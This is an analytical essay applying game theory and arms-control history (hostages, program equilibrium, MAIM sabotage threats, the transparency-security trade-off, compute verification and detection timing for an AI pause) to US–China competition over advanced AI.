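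Mistaken findings of guilt weaken the arrangement. Suppose a state that keeps its promise still loses its deposit with probability f. Only the difference between d and f now deters cheating, so the main condition becomes (d − f)D > T − R. If d is 50% and f is 10%, the deposit must exceed 5, and honest states lose about 0.5 on average. If d is only 20%, the deposit must exceed 20, and honest states lose about 2, which leaves each with 1, the same as if they had raced. No deposit works with a test that poor, because a smaller one would not deter cheating and honest states would lose even more with a larger one.

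A player can also stake something other than money. The sociologist Werner Raub calls the general case posting a hostage and surveys it in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009). His main example is an employer who hesitates to train an employee because the employee might leave for a better job. The employee can sign a contract to repay the training costs if he leaves, or he can buy a house near work, which makes leaving expensive without any contract. Only the employee can cheat in this example, so the only condition is that the hostage must be worth more to him than T − R.

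Raub adds that a hostage can compensate the victim of a breach as well as deter one. If the victim receives the hostage, S rises. In the deposit example, if the average loss of 2.5 went to the victim, a state that restrained alone would expect 2.5 instead of 0. This could matter a great deal to a government that fears being left behind, though it would also give that government a reason to accuse its rival falsely. Willingness to post a hostage can also signal an intention to keep the promise, since an employee who expects to leave soon is less likely to buy the house.

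Somebody also has to bear the cost of setting up and running the scheme. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) includes this cost in a model of technology choice, where the side that proposes an agreement pays to arrange it and anyone who breaks it compensates the other. In the original table, each state gets only 2 more from mutual restraint than from mutual racing, so a state would not pay more than 2 for the arrangement.

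Schelling seriously considered the use of hostages between nations. If the United States sent all its five-year-olds to kindergarten in Russia, he suggested, an American nuclear attack on Russia would be almost unthinkable. An agreement to leave cities undefended has much the same effect without moving anyone, because it leaves each population exposed to attack by the other side. His main worry was that neither side can be sure what the other values. For example, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he cares about her.

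Companies do something similar when they tie themselves to a partner. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) observes that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly with irreversible, specialised investments. Commitments are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, while threats are one side's attempt to gain an advantage. By that reasoning, two AI developers that each relied on equipment the other controlled would have more to lose from breaking an agreement than two that could easily do without each other.

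### Courts, reputations and delegates

Companies can enforce promises in court, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes in a review of commitment devices that a contract cannot cover every situation and is costly to enforce. Courts also refuse to enforce some agreements, including contracts in restraint of trade, and an agreement between competing developers to slow down might be one of them.

Schelling thought that when a state broke an agreement, the only punishment anyone could count on was that the victim would end the agreement. In the original table, both sides would then return to racing. A treaty therefore lowers the payoff from cheating only if it adds another penalty or speeds up the response.

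A reputation can serve as a deposit that no third party needs to hold. A government known for breaking agreements may find it harder to make new ones, and this expected loss counts against racing just as dD does. This works only if other countries can see both the promise and the breach, and if the government still needs their cooperation after cheating. The second condition is doubtful if cheating makes it the dominant power.

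Another approach is to make racing physically harder. Schelling suggests that two countries wanting to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy whatever makes it useful. Rebuilding takes time and money, so the destruction lowers T. But a state that destroys its own capability has made an unconditional promise, and it gets S if its rival keeps racing.

States can reduce the risk of being cheated by proceeding in small steps. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first could give the full million and then see the other give nothing. If they take turns making small payments, neither risks more than one instalment. Two states that each agreed to dismantle ten facilities could likewise take turns dismantling one at a time. This would work less well for research, where a single discovery might be worth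 more than all the facilities.

A state can also hand the decision to someone with different interests. Suppose A pays an independent agency a fee of 0.5 to copy B's choice, and the agency gets nothing if it does otherwise. The agency has no stake in winning, so it matches B. B therefore restrains, and A keeps 2.5. The arrangement has the same weakness as the house buyer's bet, because A could pay to be released. Once B has restrained, A would gain 2 if the agency raced, so A could easily offer the agency more than the fee. *Conditional Recall* also warns that mediators may pursue interests of their own.

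### Programs that read each other

When both sides say "I will restrain if you will", their promises sound circular because each seems to be waiting for the other. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Schelling's 1956 article and to a 1971 book by Nigel Howard, in which only one player at a time could make its choice depend on the other's. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz later showed how both players could do so at once.

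In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program as text before choosing for its player. Suppose both players submit the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

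Tennenholtz proved a more general result that resembles the folk theorem for repeated games. Programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The programs can punish a deviation without waiting for another round because they detect it before anyone acts.

The identical-text rule is fragile because two programs that behave identically but differ by a comma would defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) addresses this with programs that reason about each other. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two differently written programs of this kind can therefore cooperate, and neither ever cooperates with an opponent that defects.

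Programs can also simulate each other, although two programs that do this may never finish. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed solving this with a program that cooperates without simulating its opponent with some small probability, and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does. If that probability is 1%, an opponent that always defects earns 1.04 on average in the original table, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs of this kind cannot sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

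This depends on each side knowing that the program it has read is the one that will decide. *Conditional Recall* points out that people may be unable to inspect the code fully, or somebody may change it afterwards. Governments also do not make decisions by running published code. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could let countries make binding commitments, but that would come too late to prevent a race to build it. For now, program equilibrium is most useful as proof that two conditional promises can support each other without circularity.

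### Promises by a side that expects to dominate

A state that wins a technology race may become too powerful for any penalty to hurt it, and its rivals can foresee this. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) identified this kind of problem as a cause of war, even between governments that understand each other perfectly.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything, and war costs each side 20, so each expects 30. By next year A will have a new weapon, and B's chance of winning will fall to 10%. B would then expect −10 from a war, so it would rather get nothing than fight. A could promise to give B 40 next year and keep 60, which both would prefer to a war now. But once A has the weapon, it will have no reason to hand over the 40. B can foresee this, so it attacks now.

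A could prevent the war by immediately giving B at least 30 in a form that A could not take back. That may be impossible if the shift in power is large and fast. Schelling described the same danger in 1960, writing that a nation close to having an unbeatable surprise weapon may have reason to renounce it, if it can find a way, before a desperate enemy strikes first.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. "Restraint" in the paper means that the United States would still build the technology but would not use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

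In the model, state A knows whether its government is benign or aggressive, but B does not. A offers a costly assurance, m. B then either attacks, in which case each side loses c, or waits. If B waits, A becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit its position. Exploitation gains an aggressive government V and a benign one nothing, and B loses more from it than from a war. Suppose V is 10, c is 3 and B's loss from exploitation is 20.

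If A incurs a penalty m only when it exploits its advantage, the assurance "ties its hands". With m = 4, an aggressive government would still gain 6 by exploiting its advantage, so the assurance would not restrain it. With m = 12, it would lose 2, so it would hold back and B could safely wait. The penalty must therefore be at least as large as V, the gain from exploiting the advantage. B still does not learn which kind of government it faces, because both kinds will accept a penalty they never expect to incur. The two kinds would behave differently only if an aggressive government preferred an immediate war to leaving its advantage unused.

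A government cannot show that it is benign by burning money. Suppose A pays m at once, whatever it does later. A benign government would pay up to 3 to avoid a war that costs it 3. An aggressive government would pay up to 13, because it could also gain 10 afterwards. An aggressive government will therefore pay any amount that a benign one would, so B learns nothing from the payment.

Patell and Guest think a refundable deposit is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The chips could stay there indefinitely, whereas the United States could safely cheat once it got back a deposit held for ten years. But a deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country made rich by advanced AI. A dominant country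 might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

The United States could back a promise of restraint with an automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts the power to its military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. The closest precedent is a rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A switch that could cripple a country's own defences would be much harder to accept, since an enemy might try to trigger it with false evidence.

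Political promises are easier to make and weaker. A president could publicly renounce such attacks, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. But American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it.

Another difficulty is that governments change. In a version of the model where a benign government may turn aggressive, B attacks if the chance of this exceeds c divided by B's loss. With the numbers above, the threshold is 3/20, or 15%. Patell and Guest present this as a threat even to an assurance that would otherwise work, but it isn't one if the penalty is at least V, because an aggressive government would then hold back too. A change of government matters only if the new leaders would gain more from domination than they would lose from the penalty. That could easily happen, since nobody knows today how much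 future leaders would value domination.

The same 15% threshold makes B easier to reassure when it is unsure of the danger. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that decisive dominance is possible, a 50% chance that A would then achieve it, and a 50% chance that A would then exploit it. B puts the risk at 12.5%, so it waits even without an assurance. Modest measures could therefore prevent a war if B starts a little above the threshold. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such measures would achieve little against a rival that was sure both that A would become dominant and that A had bad intentions.

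### Concessions that an aggressor would not make

A sacrifice can reassure a rival, even though burnt money fails to do so in this model. The political scientist Andrew Kydd gave a well-known account of how in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In it, a state that wants only security makes a limited concession before the main decision. The concession must be large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would refuse to make it, but small enough that a state seeking security will take the risk.

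A concession can show that a state is peaceful only if an aggressor would lose more by making it. Suppose that gaining a rival's trust is worth 5 to a peaceful state and 7 to an aggressive one, which hopes to abuse that trust. If each would lose 2 by making the concession, both will make it and the rival learns nothing. If the peaceful state would lose 2 and the aggressive one 8, only the peaceful state will make it.

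Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same, and withdraw several tank divisions from eastern Europe. A government that only wanted to defend itself could spare those tanks more easily than one that was planning to invade western Europe.

An equivalent is harder to find for AI. The chips and models that would help an aggressor are largely the same ones that a peaceful country wants for its economy, so giving them up might hurt both kinds of government about equally. This kind of reassurance is also most useful in a trust dilemma, because in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma a rival has reason to race even if it trusts the other side.

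### Threatening sabotage

Threats can change a rival's choice without anyone having to trust the winner. Schelling pointed out that a promise has to be carried out when it succeeds, but a threat only when it fails. Because a government doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, it may be tempted to threaten more than it needs to. An excessive threat becomes dangerous if the other side misunderstands or miscalculates, or if the threat is carried out by accident.

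*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy of this kind, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They might secretly degrade the training of a new model or physically damage data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

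Sabotage would work by lowering T. Suppose a successful attack reduces the racing state's payoff in the original table from 5 to 0. If the attack has more than a 40% chance of success, racing alone would earn the state less than 0.6 × 5, or 3, on average, so it will prefer mutual restraint, which earns 3.

The other state must also be willing to attack. If it does nothing, it gets 0. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of bringing both sides back to 1, but might start a war that lowers the saboteur's payoff by 10. Before counting the risk of war, sabotage gains the state 0.5 on average, so the threat is credible only if the chance of war is below 5%. If losing the race were a disaster worth −10 instead of 0, the state would attack even if the chance of war were as high as 55%. The threat's credibility therefore depends largely on how bad losing would be.

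This helps explain why people disagree about MAIM. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that an intelligence explosion could let the leader interfere with its rivals' projects and build new weapons. A Chinese government that expected this would have strong reasons to act early, and it would be no safer if the United States lost control of its system instead. A government that expected slower progress would have much less reason to risk a war.

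Michael Mazarr of RAND called the proposal useful and thought-provoking but rejected its central threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons. He had already criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

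Schelling's work suggests a partial reply, which is that a threat can deter even if its maker will probably not carry it out, provided the possible harm is great enough. If a war would leave the racing state with −15, a 10% chance of war lowers the expected payoff of racing alone from 5 to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3, which is enough to cancel its advantage. But a policy that deters by creating a risk of war can also cause the war, so it is a poor substitute for a reliable way to disable a data centre.

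MAIM also needs a clear line that rivals must not cross. Schelling advised attaching threats to visible acts and leaving as little room for judgement as possible. He warned that an opponent may advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify a drastic response. Rivals could easily do this with AI, since each new model may be only a little better than the last. Schelling's remedy was to answer small steps with small punishments. Covert interference with training might fit that advice better than missile strikes, but the targeted government may not know who was responsible or what it should stop doing.

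A rival must also believe it will escape sabotage if it holds back. If it expects an attack whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason for restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) shows how this condition can fail. In its simplest model, the United States and China play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which both would grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Sabotage in this model is part of the race. To use it as a deterrent instead, a state has to make a credible promise to refrain when its rival complies.

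Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. His result for repeated play differs from that of the models in which the threat of future retaliation sustains restraint. Cooperation becomes possible once he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

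## Why inspection can threaten the side inspected

A deposit or a conditional promise works only if each side can tell whether the other is racing. The simplest way to find out is to let inspectors in, but states have rarely agreed to this. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals that arm only to keep up with each other could all save money by stopping together. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough to explain why arms races continue, because a state can remove that fear by giving its rival enough access to check.

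According to Coe and Vaynman, access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected side. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. For example, inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base, or how good the permitted weapons are. A state may therefore refuse inspection even if it intends to keep the agreement and would gain from it.

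### Open enough and safe enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain over a dispute for an unlimited number of rounds. State B can arm itself, and state A watches for signs of this. (The results are similar when both can arm and inspect.) In each round, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action, such as going to war, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success makes B stronger, so A has to offer it more from then on. If the attempt fails, A notices it with probability τ.

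Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or acts. Under a deal, B does not arm, and A gives it a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. Let G be the total that the two states save by keeping the deal, and W how much better off B is with the new weapon than it would be under punishment. With δ as the discount factor, a deal without inspections is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλW − k.

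The left side is what B puts at risk by cheating. A can offer B a reward of up to G for keeping the deal, and B loses it if its attempt to arm succeeds, which A is sure to notice, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance that arming succeeds multiplied by the value of success, minus the cost of trying. A can rely on its own spies and satellites if B would lose at least as much from cheating, on average, as it would gain.

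Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dispute is worth 10 a round, or 100 in all at δ = 0.9. Without a deal, A would fight, leaving itself with 50 and B with 30, so G is 20. Having the weapon is worth 80 to B, so W is 50. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 1 and has a 20% chance of success. A deal without inspections is possible if A has at least a 31% chance of noticing a failed attempt. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, A would need at least a 56% chance of noticing a failed one.

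If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can admit inspectors, which raises τ. But what the inspectors learn may also raise A's payoff from fighting, until A would rather attack than keep the deal. B can also expel the inspectors and start arming. For the deal to hold, each state must get at least as much from it as from breaking it. In the example, the rounds after the current one are worth 90 in total. B would get 35 by expelling the inspectors and arming, so the deal can give A at most 55. Since A could use its new knowledge only in the next round, its payoff from fighting can rise from 50 to about 61 before the deal fails (0.9 × 61 is about 55). If every inspection thorough enough to deter B raised A's payoff above 61, no deal would be possible.

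Coe and Vaynman find that when inspection gives A no military advantage, a deal is always possible, however much B would gain by cheating, and monitoring never has to be perfect. This depends on their assumption that rounds are short, so B can make little progress before A reacts. In the example, if B had more than a 42% chance of success in a single round, even certain detection would not deter it.

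Coe and Vaynman also treat arming as a pure cost, which suits missiles better than AI, because a country that develops AI can sell it. If each attempt to arm earned B 5 instead of costing it 1, A would need a 72% chance, rather than 31%, of noticing a failed attempt.

### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the international inspectors who had arrived after the 1991 Gulf War. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters.

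The places inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam's regime to show them. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost all the obstruction happened at sites like these. Iraqi officials discuss in captured recordings whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

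The United States could not rely on its own intelligence instead, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings support the claim about inspection better than the claim about the war. The United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and may have wanted more than disarmament. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to be permanent.

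Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships and other large warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 required no inspections. The largest warships took years to build, usually in the open where spies and journalists could see them, and American officials considered them "easy to count and difficult to hide". Spies might miss a small breach of the tonnage limits, but such a breach mattered little. The treaties held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

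Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. A factory that made commercial aircraft could soon turn to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspection could have worked, since Allied supervisors had successfully checked Germany's disarmament after the First World War. But Britain's military stocks had run so low that it did not want anyone to count them, not even France, which it had promised to help defend against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. This is probably Coe and Vaynman's best case. The same governments managed to limit ships but not aircraft in the same period, so general distrust cannot explain the difference.

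The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory.

Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles, which could move at night on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites at any time and place, but later decided it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about American radar and stealth technology. The 1987 treaty that eliminated these missiles used narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed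 inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often the trade-off decides the outcome. Other scholars put more weight on domestic opposition or on a belief that military superiority was within reach. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents win the argument because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept, and that even a government seeking superiority would prefer to get it cheaply.

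### Four kinds of dual-use technology

Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, extended the argument in 2023 by asking why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. They sorted 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see. Because some technologies changed over time, the study covers 29 cases.

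| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 (2 cases) | Inspection is risky but less necessary. Example: warships (16 cases) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Close inspection is necessary but tolerable. Example: nuclear technology (6 cases) | Close inspection is necessary and risky. Example: spacecraft since 1970 (5 cases) |

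Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the agreements of the 1970s possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit satellites. The two changes came at about the same time and probably reinforced each other, since a satellite is most useful when there is something distinctive to photograph.

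Warships are also easy to recognise by their guns and armour, but navies use them for many purposes, and inspectors in a shipyard could learn a great deal. For such technologies, states have relied on their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors may go. The Korean armistice, for example, let inspectors count certain weapons only at designated ports of entry.

Nuclear technology has the opposite problem. Inspectors need close access to tell civilian uranium enrichment from military enrichment. But most countries keep their nuclear facilities separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

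Arms control agreements almost never emerge for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and it contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology. The one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of verification.

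Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons show how such talks fail. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1979, despite their rivalry.

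Vaynman and Volpe examined just five cases and used their own judgment to classify each technology. They also claim only that these two properties make agreement harder or easier when other things are equal.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in the dead zone because an AI system's purpose may be visible only in its code, and because armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things that inspecting one system could reveal much about others. But AI is not among their 24 technologies, all of which are weapons or the craft that carry them. The US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) is similarly sceptical, calling it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. Its reasons are that AI is a general-purpose capability and that countries compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent.

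Dasdan considers military and civilian AI inseparable. He sees a further difficulty in commercial competition, which would continue to drive AI forward even if governments overcame their military rivalry. But he considers large-scale computing partly observable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that satellite images and suppliers' records could help reveal hidden data centres.

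Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed but think that a superintelligence project would be different. It would need the largest data centres, unlike most civilian work, and no economy depends on a superintelligence while nobody has built one. They suggest keeping the computers that train such systems away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors of one would not see the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites.

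The second half of Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger than the first. A company training a better commercial model may use the same chips and similar methods as a superintelligence project, so an inspector who sees a huge data centre learns its size but not its purpose. They acknowledge that even size could become a poor guide if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

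Governments could avoid having to determine what each large training project is for by limiting all of them. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easier to check than one on military vehicles alone, but it would have deprived the civilian economy of vehicles. A limit on all large training projects would likewise be easier to check than a limit on military ones, but it would sacrifice civilian benefits.

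Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places the computing behind advanced AI somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. The chips and buildings are easy to see, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To confirm that a run stayed below the declared size limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and for what. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

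It therefore makes more sense to classify particular AI agreements than AI as a whole. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) do this in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared goal, but not yet rules on what data centres compute. They think states could probably verify such rules after five years of serious effort, but expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so their forecasts do not depend on training staying concentrated in a few huge ones.

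### Better tools for inspectors and for spies

The trade-off would disappear if an inspection could reveal only whether a state had complied. The missile sensor of 1987 came close to this for one factory. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that modern cryptography could do the same for computing. One side runs an agreed program on its own private data, and the other side sees only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. Both sides can check in advance what a program will record and transmit, which they can't do with human inspectors, who notice and remember things they were not sent to look for.

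The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this with private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks existing methods are good enough for commercial AI but warns against trusting them with state secrets, because they were not built to withstand the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a highly secure data centre that both sides would oversee and use to check records of earlier computing. Other proposals would build the checks into the chips, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests this could help resolve the trade-off.

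A neutral site resembles the older idea of having a third party inspect and report only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but both sides must trust the third party to be impartial and to keep spies out. The inspection teams in Iraq failed to keep spies out. A jointly overseen data centre would have no inspectors for a spy agency to recruit, but people would still have to build and guard it.

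The main objection to inspection is that better tools for checking compliance are often better tools for spying. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, asks three things about any new technology: how much it lets a state see without its rival's consent, whether it makes hiding things easier, and whether a state can prove that it is collecting only what it agreed to collect. She calls this last ability "demonstrable control". A fixed camera offers a good deal of it because both sides know where the camera points and how sharp its pictures are, while an inspector offers less because nobody can check what he remembers.

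By these tests, small commercial satellites make agreements more likely. They photograph countries from outside whether or not there is an agreement, so using them to check compliance exposes nothing new. Drones work well for watching from a distance but poorly for agreed inspections, because they can easily stray from an approved route. Vaynman expects AI to make inspection-based agreements less likely. A rival with good AI might combine a harmless-looking detail with thousands of others, so the inspected state can no longer tell what it needs to hide. The rival could try to reassure the inspected state by explaining how its AI works, but that would reveal secrets of its own.

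As a remedy, Vaynman suggests that rivals develop monitoring tools together from the start, as the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes did even when relations were tense. Harack's method follows the same principle, since both sides can examine the program before it runs. This largely meets Vaynman's objection about what a monitoring tool collects.

It does less to stop a rival from drawing conclusions from the permitted results. Daley points out that a series of brief reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with data on electricity use, hiring and supplies. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not across a full inspection system facing a hostile state. Still, a rival can track hiring and photograph power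 stations without any agreement, so only the extra information that inspection provides should count against it.

No system removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. Daley fears that this doubt could undo the benefits of better tools. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the fear worse. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither side based its number on a calculation of what inspectors needed to detect. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have required inspectors.

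## How soon cheating must be detected

The number of inspections an agreement needs depends partly on how soon a violation must be detected, which depends on what the injured side can still do in response. Proof of a violation doesn't deter cheating if it arrives after the cheater has won, or if it arrives early but the injured side would harm itself more by responding than by ignoring the breach.

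Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much time there would be to respond to a breach of an agreement to pause AI, and how much monitoring that would take. He starts from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and would stop advancing their most capable AI from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause.

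Gan's main example is a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up with the leader's frozen technology, minus any time the leader needs to restart. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months. This figure and the six-month lag are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower makes most of its early progress (81% in Gan's model) by absorbing the leader's discoveries, and it has fewer left to absorb as the gap closes.

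### Whether the injured side would answer

Gan derives his four payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and restraint reduces it by 0.2.

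| Outcome for the country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and nobody answers (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both restrain (R) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (P) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It restrains while the other breaks out (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the leader discovers a breakout in time, it gets 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by continuing to wait. It therefore restarts, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

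That threat depends on how dangerous a race would be. If a race between both sides carried more than about a 53% chance of catastrophe, instead of 40%, restarting would be worth less than 0.6. The game would then be Chicken, and the follower could cheat without worrying about being discovered.

Gan runs into this problem when he replaces the assumed risks with those from his simulation of AI development, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement can last only until month 10.4. In a milder simulation, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from restraint that the agreement fails almost at once.

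### Why a one-in-three chance of discovery can deter

Suppose the other side discovers a breakout in time with probability q. The cheater then expects 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q, while restraint earns 2.5. Cheating does not pay if

q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. (The same ratio gives the lowest discount factor at which permanent retaliation deters a breach.) Such a low chance is enough because a cheater loses 1.5 if the other side catches it in time and gains only 0.7 if it gets away with the breach.

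At that level of monitoring, 68% of attempted breakouts would still succeed. The agreement relies on neither side wanting to try, so it gives little protection against a government that values winning more than its rival assumed. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, for example, the chance of discovery would have to be 50%.

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of discoveries per month while a breakout is under way. If the response window lasts w months, the chance of discovering nothing in time is e⁻ᵐʷ. Deterrence therefore requires

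m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)] / w,

which with these payoffs is 0.383/w. For a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319, or one discovery every 31 months on average. The average wait can be longer than the window because only about a third of breakouts have to come to light in time.

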